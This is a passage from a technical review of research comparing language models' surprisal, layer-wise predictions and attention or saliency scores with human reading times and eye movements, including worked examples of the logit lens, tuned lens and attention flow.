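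Michaelov and Levy tested the idea in three experiments. In the first, they computed n-gram surprisal from six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared it with reading times in the Provo corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisal generally correlated best with reading times, and the correlation weakened with each longer n-gram. Using more text didn't weaken the correlations for unigrams and bigrams, so they showed no inverse trend.

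The second experiment measured how strongly surprisal from each checkpoint of ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, correlated with n-gram surprisal and with reading times. The two correlations rose and fell together during training. The third experiment added two model families and the GECO corpus. For gaze duration, the correlation between resemblance to a bigram model and match with reading times was between 0.967 and 0.993 for every family on both corpora.

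These figures are not conclusive. An untrained model resembles neither n-grams nor readers, so both correlations are bound to rise early in training, and successive checkpoints of one model are far from independent. Michaelov and Levy also did not control for word length and frequency, which may account for part of the match. The best neural checkpoints correlated slightly better with reading times than the n-grams did, so something besides n-gram statistics must contribute. Michaelov and Levy claim only that n-grams best capture the part of human prediction that shows in the reading of ordinary text.

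Larger language models can predict one human measure better and another worse. Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, used surprisal from Pythia models to predict reading times from four datasets and the N400, a brain response, from nine earlier studies. Beyond two billion training tokens, larger models and more training worsened the fit to reading times but improved the fit to the N400.

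### Chinese, and one novel that breaks the pattern

Nearly all of this evidence is from English. In October 2026, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, reported a similar test for Mandarin. They trained five models, with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text, and saved 40 checkpoints of each. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal on Chinese reading times. Zhu and colleagues found one in all three of their corpora, at every checkpoint, but the effect of model size depended on the corpus. The table gives the gain in log-likelihood from surprisal late in training:

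| Corpus | Measure | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN (detective novel) | Gaze duration | 990 | 1,086 | 1,206 | 1,249 | 1,322 |
| GECO-CN (detective novel) | Total reading time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP (news reports) | Gaze duration | 221 | 237 | 227 | 179 | 170 |
| HKP (news reports) | Total reading time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
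| MECO (encyclopedic texts) | Gaze duration | 99 | 82 | 81 | 54 | 28 |
| MECO (encyclopedic texts) | Total reading time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

The gains are sums over each corpus, and GECO-CN has by far the most data, so numbers are comparable only within a row. On the novel, larger models were better throughout. On the encyclopedic texts, the largest model was clearly the worst. By the end of training, it had lost 85% of its best fit to total reading time. The news reports fall in between, with small or medium-sized models fitting best. There, the largest model's fit to total reading time peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure.

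The n-gram account explains only some of this. On the news and encyclopedic texts, fit declined as the models' surprisal drifted away from trigram surprisal. But the largest model's surprisal drifted as far on the novel as on the news reports. The model lost only 3% of its best fit to total reading time on the novel, compared with 24% on the news. Zhu and colleagues took their n-gram counts from Wikipedia, which may be a poor match for the novel, a detective story.

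Zhu and colleagues leave open whether genre explains the difference, because the novel is their only narrative text and something else peculiar to that corpus could be responsible. Genre alone is an unlikely explanation, since the English GECO is also a detective novel and larger models fitted it worse in both the study of rare words and the study of leakage. The Zhu and English results also differ in language, readers and models, any of which might matter. A single corpus is evidently not enough to establish how model size affects fit.

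### What a human standard would select

A developer who chose among the fully trained Pythia models by how well their surprisal fits English reading times would pick the one with 70 million parameters over the one with 12 billion. If the developer could also choose earlier checkpoints, they would stop training after two billion of the 300 billion tokens. Michaelov and Bergen found that models improve most at simple next-word prediction during those first two billion tokens, and afterwards keep getting better at producing coherent text. The developer would therefore give up much of what makes a language model useful.

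This is a serious problem for the simplest form of the proposal, which treats closeness to human reading times as desirable in a model's output. Knowing that Presley was born in Tupelo doesn't make someone a worse reader, and a chatbot is better if it can supply that fact. Oh and Linzen call for less superhuman models as tools for studying people, but note that superhuman prediction is harmless or even desirable in many applications. A small model may well be the better choice for narrower purposes where predictions should match a reader's expectations, such as finding the words in a leaflet that will slow people down.

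It is uncertain how far the trend continues. The largest model in these comparisons is the 66-billion-parameter OPT, which Meta released in 2022. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, the largest Chinese model 1.4 billion, and the largest model with leak-free training text 162 million. None of the studies tested how well a current frontier model predicts reading times. Frontier models are also trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, which changes their next-word probabilities, so we can't assume that the trend up to OPT holds for them.

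The comparisons also use only the probabilities that a model produces after its last layer. Softening those probabilities with temperature scaling improves the fit without changing what the model has learned. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), the internal layers of larger models fit human reading behaviour well. A large model's final probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to how human-like its earlier processing is.

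## Do the layers of a model line up with the stages of human reading?

A transformer processes every word through its layers in a fixed order. Reading seems to have an order too, with people recognising a word before they fit it into the sentence. If the two orders matched, early layers would correspond to early measures such as first fixation duration, and late layers to late measures such as total reading time. Researchers could then use what they know about a reading measure to make a first guess at what the corresponding layers do.

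Research on models gives some reason to expect their layers to line up with the stages of human reading. *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that BERT forms small units, such as the subject noun phrase, in its lower layers and links the main verb to its dependents in the higher ones. The analogy is loose, though, because a transformer applies all its layers to every word, however easy, whereas a reader's eyes often move on while the brain is still processing the previous word.

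### An early comparison with GPT-2

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt at such a comparison in *Probing Large Language Models from A Human Behavioral Perspective*. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and the second release of ZuCo, in which 18 people read more than 700 English sentences. They correlated values from every feed-forward network and attention head with five eye measures: first fixation duration, gaze duration, go-past time, total reading time, and single fixation duration, which covers only words that a reader fixated exactly once.

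In the feed-forward networks, the correlation shrank over the first three layers, rose to a peak at layer 6 and fell again in the last four. In the attention heads, it was weak in the first four layers and stronger in later layers, and it did not fall at the end. The abstract describes the correlations as rising with depth from the middle layers in both components, which is true only of the attention heads.

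Wang and colleagues suggest that the upper feed-forward networks take in less important words, which people disregard. This treats a long fixation as a sign of importance, although it may only show that a word was hard to read. They also don't specify how they turn a feed-forward network's output, a vector of 768 numbers, into the single value they correlate with reading times, so it is hard to know what that value measures.

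Their results for word probability are stranger. In natural reading, the rank correlation between a word's probability and its gaze duration was −0.33 for an n-gram model and −0.52 for an LSTM, but +0.33 for GPT-2. GPT-2's correlations were also positive for the other four measures and for sentences that people read with a specific task in mind. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 resembles human readers more than the simpler models do, because more attention to crucial words goes with more confident predictions.

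The positive correlation for GPT-2 means that people tended to look longer at words to which the model gave higher probability. Surprisal theory predicts a negative correlation, as was found for the simpler models, because likely words should take less time to read. In OneStop, people looked longer at words with higher GPT-2 surprisal, as the theory predicts.

The paper describes no controls for word length or frequency. Adding them would probably bring the −0.52 correlation closer to zero, since long and rare words tend to have both low probabilities and long fixations. But the same confound should also have made GPT-2's correlation negative, so it can't explain why that correlation is positive.

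A technical error might explain the result. GPT-2 splits many long words into several tokens. Suppose a long surname consists of three tokens with probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/10 and 9/10. The probability of the whole word is their product, 9 in 100,000. A program that kept only the last token's probability would record 9/10, and long words in general would look easy to predict. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't explain how it handled such words. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence that GPT-2's predictions resemble a reader's.

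### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Later studies compare layers by a quantity with a clearer meaning, the surprisal that a word would have if the model stopped at that layer. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist took the calculation that turns a model's last vector into probabilities, applied it to the vectors of earlier layers and called the technique the logit lens. (Logits are the scores that go into softmax.) For one word and one layer, it works like this:

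1. Run the text before the word through the model, and take the vector $h_\ell$ that layer $\ell$ produces at the last position.
2. Skip the remaining layers and apply the normalisation, a rescaling of the vector, that normally follows the last one.
3. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix $W$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities with softmax, look up the word that actually came next, and take the negative logarithm.

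In symbols, the prediction at layer $\ell$ is

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Doing this at every layer gives a series of surprisals for each word instead of one.

The weakness of the method is that $W$ belongs to the last layer, and earlier layers may store the same information in a different form. For example, a model could have a vocabulary of only two words, "twelve" and "loudly", and vectors of two numbers. In the last layer, the first number is the score of "twelve" and the second is the score of "loudly". (The example leaves out the normalisation.) After "The clock chimed", the last layer produces (2, 0), which gives "twelve" a probability of 0.88. If a middle layer holds the same information with the numbers swapped, as (0, 2), the logit lens gives "twelve" a probability of only 0.12, or 3.1 bits of surprisal, although the layer contains everything needed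 to predict it.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are the only new parts. Training adjusts them on ordinary text to bring the prediction at layer $\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction, while the model stays the same. In the example, training would set $A_\ell$ to swap the two numbers back, and "twelve" would again have a probability of 0.88 and a surprisal of 0.2 bits. Neither lens uses data from human readers, so a match with reading times doesn't come from training the lens to produce it.

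The logit lens is especially unreliable near the input. GPT-2 and OPT use the same matrix to encode input words and to score possible next words, and Riccio and Maturo report that the logit lens therefore gives the next word a surprisal of tens of nats before the first layer. They also note that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the publicly released tuned lenses as severely undertrained. The studies below that use a tuned lens rely on those releases.

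### Fast and slow measures

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues applied the logit lens to 30 open models, from a Pythia with 14 million parameters to a Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. They could also use the tuned lens for 14. They measured how well surprisal from each layer fitted 15 human datasets, controlling for length, frequency and the two preceding words.

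The datasets cover two fast measures, gaze duration and self-paced reading time, and two slower ones, the N400 (a brain response) and the Maze task, in which people choose at each step which of two words continues the sentence. The table shows selected results with the logit lens, as the gain in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over models. Each column covers a fifth of the layers, starting from the input.

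| Text and measure | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee, gaze duration | 14.13 | 14.78 | 14.92 | 13.38 | 9.84 |
| ZuCo, gaze duration | 38.10 | 38.13 | 35.59 | 29.82 | 15.94 |
| UCL sentences, gaze duration | 22.11 | 23.39 | 22.83 | 15.77 | 6.53 |
| Filler sentences, gaze duration | 6.66 | 5.83 | 6.48 | 7.31 | 10.36 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced | 9.85 | 9.75 | 8.44 | 5.68 | 2.67 |
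| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.18 | 3.00 | 5.69 | 12.06 | 23.77 |
| Filler sentences, Maze | 5.39 | 3.01 | 5.08 | 21.97 | 60.89 |
| ZuCo, N400 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 56.86 | 38.04 | 22.77 | 16.07 | 22.58 |

Natural Stories shows the contrast best because both rows use the same text. The first fifth of the layers fits self-paced reading almost four times as well as the last fifth, while the last fifth fits the Maze task twenty times as well as the first. This makes sense because readers in a self-paced task can press the button before fully understanding a word, whereas choosing the right continuation in a Maze requires using the sentence so far.

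The evidence for the N400 is less consistent. In ZuCo, which recorded eye movements and brain responses from the same people at the same time, gaze durations fit best in the second fifth of the layers and the N400 in the fourth, as the idea of stages predicts, but the N400 gain there is tiny. Across all eight N400 datasets, the best fit was in the last fifth three times and in the first fifth twice. On the UCL sentences, the best fit to the N400 is in the first fifth with the logit lens but in the last fifth with the tuned lens.

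In an earlier version of their paper, Kuribayashi and colleagues tested the overall pattern on 21 models, using a regression over 15,833 combinations of dataset, model and layer. Compared with gaze duration, fit shifted towards later layers for the N400 and the Maze task. This held when they used only words at the ends of sentences and clauses, which matters because many N400 experiments record only those words. But neighbouring layers of one model give very similar surprisals, so the number of independent observations is far below 15,833. When they added measures from the UCL sentences, including second-pass gaze duration and a later brain response, they could not confirm that fast responses match early layers and slow ones match late layers.

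Hayakawa and Saggion's study of foreign-language readers adds support from newer models and a different pair of measures, gaze duration and total reading time. Their depth score is higher when the fit to reading times is concentrated in later layers. For readers with large vocabularies, the score was higher for total reading time than for gaze duration in all 12 models, by an average of 0.050, which is four layers in an 80-layer model. For readers with small vocabularies, it was higher in 10 of the 12, by 0.030. The direction is quite consistent, but largely the same layers fit both measures. Hayakawa and Saggion warn against equating layers with stages of human cognition.

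They also tested whether choosing a layer helps on a text the regression has not seen. They fitted the regression to 11 of the 12 MECO texts, chose the best layer on those, and predicted average gaze durations in the twelfth. The chosen layer gave a smaller error than the final layer in 21 of 24 comparisons. For readers with small vocabularies, though, a regression with only word length and frequency was off by about 9% on a typical word. Among these readers, the best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reduced that error by only about a thirtieth.

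The choice of layer can make little difference to the predicted reading time. In the same Llama model, the surprisal of the word "improves" in one of the texts is 1.57 at the final layer and 8.87 at layer 46, the layer that fitted the other texts best. Yet the regressions using these two values both predict a gaze duration of about 354 ms, while the readers took about 279 ms.

### Why early layers fit ordinary reading

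Kuribayashi and colleagues argue that larger models seem to fit reading times worse only because earlier studies used only the final layer. With each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted reading times as well as smaller ones or better. The clearest exception was the Maze task on Natural Stories, where larger models still fitted worse.

Taking the best layer favours large models somewhat, because a model with 80 layers has more chances of a lucky result than a model with 6. Riccio and Maturo point out that the study chose the best layer for each dataset and measure using the same data it was evaluated on. But the result doesn't depend on only a few lucky layers. In the earlier version, Kuribayashi and colleagues counted how many layers of the billion-parameter models beat the best final-layer score in the same family, and the share was typically about 80%. The share varied a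 lot, and no layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia beat that score on the Dundee corpus.

Early layers may fit ordinary reading because they use less context. Kuribayashi and colleagues correlated each layer's surprisal with that of a bigram model and with the final surprisal of the 66-billion-parameter OPT. The correlation with the bigram model fell steadily with depth, while the correlation with OPT rose. Using the best internal layer instead of the last one reduced errors most on long and rare words, which large models predict too well to match human readers. These results agree with Michaelov and Levy's n-gram account of ordinary reading.

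If so, early layers might match gaze duration because they are the part of a large model that behaves most like a simple one, and the model needn't pass through the same stages as a reader. The same explanation covers the Maze results, because the Maze task makes readers use context more than ordinary reading does.

Results for other languages are mixed. Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis with gaze durations in 13 languages and a family of multilingual models. An earlier layer again usually fitted better than the last one, in 55 of 66 comparisons. But the best layers were deeper than in the English experiments, and in several languages larger models still fitted worse. One possible reason is that multilingual models seem to process other languages partly through English in their middle layers.

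### Sentences that mislead the reader

A 2026 follow-up by the same group, *Dual Alignment between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, found the reverse pattern in syntactically difficult sentences. According to Hayakawa and Saggion's summary, surprisal from deeper layers better captures the difficulty of these sentences, while surprisal from shallower layers fits ordinary reading better.

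Hale's example, "The horse raced past the barn fell", suggests why. A bigram model predicts "fell" only from "barn", so it gives the word the same surprisal here as in "Last winter the barn fell". Only a model that has taken "raced" as the main verb would give "fell" a high surprisal because it doesn't fit the sentence. If early layers resemble a bigram model, surprisal computed from them will miss most of the difficulty that makes people stop at that word.

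The follow-up also measured how much the model's prediction changes between the first layer and the last. According to Riccio and Maturo, such measures improved the fit to self-paced reading times for garden-path sentences beyond surprisal alone. Suppose one word has a surprisal of 5 bits at the first layer and 9 at the last, and another has 9 at both. Surprisal theory predicts the same reading time for both, but a measure of change distinguishes them.

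These results make it hard to match each reading measure to one group of layers. In the 2025 study, the early layers best fit self-paced reading times for Natural Stories, but the late layers do better on garden-path sentences, also measured by self-paced reading. There was already a hint of this in the table, where the last fifth of the layers best fit gaze durations on filler sentences written for a psycholinguistic experiment. The best layer therefore depends on what the reader has to work out as well as on how early the measure is.

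### Whole vectors in five languages

A lens reduces the vector at each layer to one number per word. Tsipidi and colleagues instead gave the regression the whole vector, to test whether the layers contain information about reading times that surprisal does not. Their main model was mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. They used Provo and the English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish parts of MECO.

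The table shows how much surprisal (first figure) and the vector from the best layer (second figure) reduced the mean squared error of a baseline regression on held-out data, in squared milliseconds. A negative figure means the error grew.

| Corpus | First fixation duration | Gaze duration | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provo, English | 2.3 / 17.9 | 40.0 / 57.2 | 290.6 / 198.1 |
| MECO, English | 11.1 / 27.7 | 51.0 / 139.9 | 605.1 / 914.9 |
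| MECO, Greek | 3.8 / 4.7 | 275.8 / 158.9 | 1,079.7 / 914.5 |
| MECO, Hebrew | 5.0 / 18.3 | 51.0 / 21.0 | 621.8 / 1,431.5 |
| MECO, Russian | 18.7 / 21.9 | 88.7 / 3.6 | 619.7 / 438.4 |
| MECO, Turkish | 2.6 / −3.7 | 186.9 / −14.1 | 1,642.9 / 973.5 |

The results in the table are more mixed than the abstract's summary, which says early layers are better for early measures and plain surprisal is better for total reading time. The vectors do better in nine of the 18 comparisons, and surprisal does better in the other nine, although it is only a single number. For first fixation duration, the vectors do better everywhere except in Turkish. For gaze duration, also an early measure, they do better only in English. For total reading time, they do better in MECO's English and Hebrew parts, contrary to the abstract. Using a monolingual Turkish model did not noticeably change the Turkish results, so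 mGPT's multilingual training probably does not explain them.

The comparison also favours the vectors, since the table shows the best of 24 layers for them but only a single result for surprisal. The results varied widely between parts of the data. Of the vectors' five gains for first fixation duration, only the one on Provo was significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.001. Combining the vector with surprisal often reduced the error further, but the error was usually not significantly lower than with surprisal alone.

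The vectors and the logit lens locate the most useful information in different parts of mGPT, so they give opposite answers about which layers are most human-like, even for the same readers. The best vector came from one of the first five layers in 14 of the 18 cases and from the last layer in the other four. The best logit-lens surprisal came from one of the last two layers in 16 of the 18.

Part of the explanation may be that the methods use different vectors. The logit lens uses the vector just before the word, when the model is still predicting it, while Tsipidi and colleagues used the vectors at the word itself, after the model had received it. In the first few layers, these vectors still contain a lot of information about which word it is, so a regression can pick up effects of spelling, frequency and grammatical category that the baseline missed. This would help most with first fixation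 duration, which reflects word recognition. It would also mean that the early layers fit well because they have changed the word's vector so little.

As a control, Tsipidi and colleagues shuffled the reading times across words before fitting the regression. Most predictors did significantly better with the real times, so the results are not just noise. The researchers did not have the computing budget to repeat the analysis with untrained networks. That second control matters because even untrained networks can do well when a regression has thousands of input values.

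### Resolution depth

Most of these studies look for the layer that fits a whole dataset best. But the prediction for one word may be almost complete after a few layers, while the prediction for another keeps changing to the end. Riccio and Maturo, in November 2026, tested whether this difference between words helps to predict reading times. They used the tuned lens to obtain each word's surprisal $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_L$, from the input to the last of $L$ layers, and defined its resolution depth as

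$$D = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i\,|s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_{i=1}^{L} |s_i - s_{i-1}|}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac{1}{2}}{L}$$

$D$ is the average of the step midpoints $v_i$, weighted by the size of the change in surprisal at each step. It ranges from near 0, for a word whose surprisal changes only at the start, to near 1, for a word whose surprisal changes only at the end.

Take two words in a model with four layers, so that the midpoints are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The surprisal of the first word goes 12, 6, 5, 4, 4, with changes of 6, 1, 1 and 0:

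$$D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 6 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot 0}{8} = \frac{1.75}{8} \approx 0.22$$

The surprisal of the second word goes 12, 12, 11, 9, 4, with changes of 0, 1, 2 and 5:

$$D = \frac{\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{5}{8}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{7}{8}\cdot 5}{8} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

Both words start at 12 and end at 4, so final surprisal alone cannot distinguish them. In the data, people read words with higher resolution depth more slowly, and they also slowed down on the words that followed. At equal surprisal, late-resolving words tended to be short and common. In OneStop with the largest GPT-2, they were often words such as "and", "in" or "for" that begin a new phrase. Riccio and Maturo suggest that predicting such words requires the wider context as well as the local context.

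They tested the effect on the same eight corpora and ten small models they had used to measure the effect of ordinary surprisal. The baseline regression included final surprisal, the model's uncertainty before the word, the total change in surprisal and the surprisal at the best single earlier layer. They then added the resolution depth of the word and of the word before it.

| Test | Gain (millinats per word) | p |
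|---|---|---|
| Resolution depth, all corpora and models pooled | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| The same with the layers in shuffled order | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Trained models, logit lens | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| Untrained networks, logit lens | −0.03 | 0.75 |
| Average over corpora | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Average over corpora, compared with shuffled layers | 0.23 | 0.016 |

Shuffling every layer except the last keeps the same surprisals but removes the gain, so the order of the layers matters, at least when all the data are pooled. Untrained networks with the same architecture also produced no gain. That control is weaker than it looks, because it had to use the logit lens, and most of the logit-lens gain comes from the first step after the input. Without that step, even the trained models gained only 0.01 millinats.

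A gain of 0.26 millinats per word adds up to 21 nats over all the words in the analysis, compared with almost 500 for the surprisal of the current word. Resolution depth contributes 2.1% as much as the surprisal of the current and preceding words together. On OneStop, where GPT-2 showed its largest effects, an increase of one standard deviation in resolution depth lengthened go-past time by about 1% on the word itself and slightly more on the next word. For a go-past time of 300 ms, the increase is 2 to 5 ms.

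The pooled figure also depends heavily on a few large corpora. GPT-2's gain falls to 0.02 without OneStop, and Pythia's falls to 0.07 without Natural Stories. Neither is then significant. On GECO, the largest corpus, the gain was close to zero for nine of the ten models. If the eight corpora are treated as a sample of all the texts one might test, the average gain is 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. A new corpus could plausibly show anything from a loss of 0.93 to a gain of 1.07.

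Small corpora lower this average because estimating two extra weights worsens prediction on new data by about $1/n$ nats per word, where $n$ is the number of words, even if the added variables are useless. MECO has 1,732 usable words, so the loss there is about 0.58 millinats per word, more than twice the pooled gain. Shuffled depths are a fairer comparison because they carry the same loss, and the real depths did better than shuffled ones in seven of the eight corpora. Resolution depth therefore probably contains some information about reading times, but too little to be of practical use in predicting them.

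It also gives little support to the idea of matching stages. The gain was 0.09 millinats for first fixation duration, 0.30 for gaze duration, 0.21 for go-past time and 0.31 for total reading time, so it did not rise steadily from early measures to late ones. Much of the information may not concern timing. Averaging each word's surprisal over all layers, which ignores their order, gained 0.14 on its own, and resolution depth added only 0.10 to that, which was not significant (p = 0.067).

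Riccio and Maturo consider two explanations. The reader's probabilities may lie somewhere between those of the different layers. In that case, the series of surprisals gives a better estimate of them, and surprisal theory can still hold. Alternatively, a word may take longer to read when predicting it takes more computation, whatever its final probability. To decide between these explanations, Riccio and Maturo propose experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping the word's probability fixed.

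## Does a model's attention fall on the words that readers look at longest?

In another group of studies, researchers score each word by how much a model relied on it, rather than by its surprisal, and compare these scores with fixation times. Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2's attention heads is one example. Researchers in this group usually treat long fixations as a sign of importance, not difficulty.

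### Three ways to score a word

Take the sentence "The film dragged" and a toy model with two layers and one attention head in each. All the numbers are invented. Each row shows how one position divides its attention among the three words:

| Attention from | to "The" | to "film" | to "dragged" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "The" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Layer 1, "film" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Layer 1, "dragged" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
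| Layer 2, "The" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, "film" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Layer 2, "dragged" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Raw attention uses these weights as they are. A word's score is the average weight it receives in one layer. In layer 2, "The" scores (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.50, "film" scores 0.23 and "dragged" scores 0.27. Real models have many heads and layers, so researchers have to decide which to use and how to combine them.

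By layer 2, however, the vector at "The" already contains information from the other two words, so weight on that position isn't simply weight on the word "The". Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, deals with this by following the weights back to the input. It treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and asks how much water could run from the top of the model to each word. Starting from "dragged" in layer 2, three routes lead to the input word "film", and each carries only as much as its narrower pipe allows:

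$$\min(0.4, 0.5) + \min(0.3, 0.3) + \min(0.3, 0.5) = 1.0$$

The same sum gives 0.9 for "dragged" and 0.4 for "The".

Gradient-based saliency measures how much a tiny change in a word's input vector would change the model's output, instead of using the attention weights. Suppose the model scores film reviews for negativity, and each word's vector has two numbers. If raising the first number for "dragged" by 0.01 raises the score by 0.012, the gradient for that number is 1.2. If the gradient for the second is 0.9, the saliency of "dragged" is $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 0.9^2} = 1.5$. Suppose also that "film" has a saliency of 0.5 and "The" has 0.1.

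Most of these studies measure human reading by relative fixation time, a reader's total reading time on a word divided by that reader's total for the sentence. For example, a reader who skips "The" and spends 200 ms on "film" and 300 ms on "dragged" has shares of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Another reader who spends 150, 250 and 600 ms on the same words has shares of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.6. The averages across the two readers are 0.075, 0.325 and 0.6. A skipped word counts as zero, so the shares reflect skipping as well as reading time.

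Spearman's rank correlation then compares the order of the words:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and $d$ is the difference between a word's two ranks. With 1 as the lowest rank, the words' ranks are 1, 2, 3 for the readers and 3, 1, 2 for raw attention. The squared differences add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/24 = -0.5$.

| | The | film | dragged | Rank correlation with readers |
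|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative fixation time | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.6 | |
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 | −0.5 |
| Attention flow | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Saliency | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

### The choice of score

Results from real models can be equally mixed. In *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of 23 native English speakers who read film plots and answered questions about them. They compared this gaze with the attention of LSTMs, CNNs (networks that process a text in short windows) and XLNet, a transformer. For XLNet they used the last layer's attention weights, which resembled human gaze significantly less than the LSTMs' attention did.

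A year later, saliency gave a much more favourable result. In *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) studied BERT and two lighter variants, using the GECO and ZuCo corpora. They hid each word of a sentence in turn, measured how sensitive the model's prediction of the hidden word was to every word in the input, and added up the results. This saliency correlated with relative fixation time at 0.48 to 0.68, depending on the model and corpus, while last-layer attention from the same models correlated at only 0.03 to 0.37.

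Attention can correlate strongly with gaze, depending on how it is measured and which layer it comes from. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) compared BERT, RoBERTa and T5 with readers in ZuCo. On 48 sentences that people read in the ordinary way, average last-layer attention correlated with gaze at 0.09 to 0.16, while attention flow correlated at 0.48 to 0.69. *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* (Mouratidi and Poesio, 2025), a later test on ZuCo, found an average correlation of 0.69 for raw attention from BERT's first layer, about the same as for BERT's saliency (0.68) and a little below its attention flow (0.74).

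The early negative results for transformers are therefore due in large part to using the last layer, where attention weights are often nearly even and each position already holds a mixture of many words. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization*, add that training on a task makes attention in the deep layers track each word's relevance to that task, and that this relevance only weakly influences how long native speakers look at a word.

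### Reading with a task

People read the 48 sentences in ZuCo both normally and while looking for a particular relation, such as one between two people named in the sentence. The correlation between BERT's attention flow and gaze fell from 0.69 in ordinary reading to 0.62 in the task. The readers' fixation times in the two conditions correlated at only 0.72, so BERT matched their ordinary reading almost as well as their task reading did. Mouratidi and Poesio put the task instructions before each sentence to make the model's situation more like the reader's, but the match with task reading was still weaker.

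Brandl and colleagues found that training BERT on the reader's task made no difference to its attention flow. By contrast, Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, tested seven models on the two ZuCo tasks, rating film reviews and finding relations, and found higher correlations after training in 12 of 14 comparisons, though some of the differences were not significant. They computed saliency from the model's score for the correct answer. On the film reviews, BERT's correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and a large GPT-2's rose from 0.48 to 0.55.

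The two results are compatible. Task training mostly changes a transformer's later layers, and the weakest connection on each route limits attention flow, so changes in the later layers may not affect the flow. Saliency, however, depends directly on the answer the model has learned to give.

Zou and colleagues also found an effect of task training, but only when readers had a detail to look for. Their main experiment used 800 passages, each read by 25 people who had seen the question first. They predicted the reading time of each word from the weights of all 144 attention heads in BERT-sized models. Predicted and actual times correlated at about 0.5 before the models had learned the task. Training improved the correlation for questions about details but not for questions about the passage as a whole. When people read without knowing the question, task training did not improve the predictions.

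### Does closer agreement mean better answers?

In Sood and colleagues' study, XLNet answered 91% of the validation questions correctly, compared with 84% for the LSTMs, whose attention was more like human gaze. For the LSTMs and CNNs, though, attention was closer to human gaze on plots where more of the models answered correctly, with correlations of about 0.7. XLNet showed no significant relationship (0.16). This contrast is hard to interpret because XLNet answered nearly every question correctly on the 32 plots that people read, leaving few errors to compare with its attention.

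Wu and colleagues' study allows a broader comparison because all seven of its models learned the same tasks. The table shows the correlation between saliency and gaze, and the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Reviews: gaze | Reviews: correct | Relations: gaze | Relations: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.61 | 75.3 | 0.53 | 57.9 |
| BERT large | 0.57 | 76.5 | 0.52 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.47 | 82.8 | 0.42 | 57.9 |
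| DistilBERT | 0.53 | 75.0 | 0.45 | 60.9 |
| GPT-2 base | 0.49 | 71.8 | 0.46 | 53.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.55 | 77.8 | 0.52 | 56.1 |
| OPT | 0.43 | 73.8 | 0.50 | 55.2 |

RoBERTa was the best at rating reviews but had the second-lowest agreement with gaze. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy is 0.25 for reviews and about 0.1 for relations, and with so few models neither differs reliably from zero. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models agreed more with the gaze of people who did the task better, and found no pattern.

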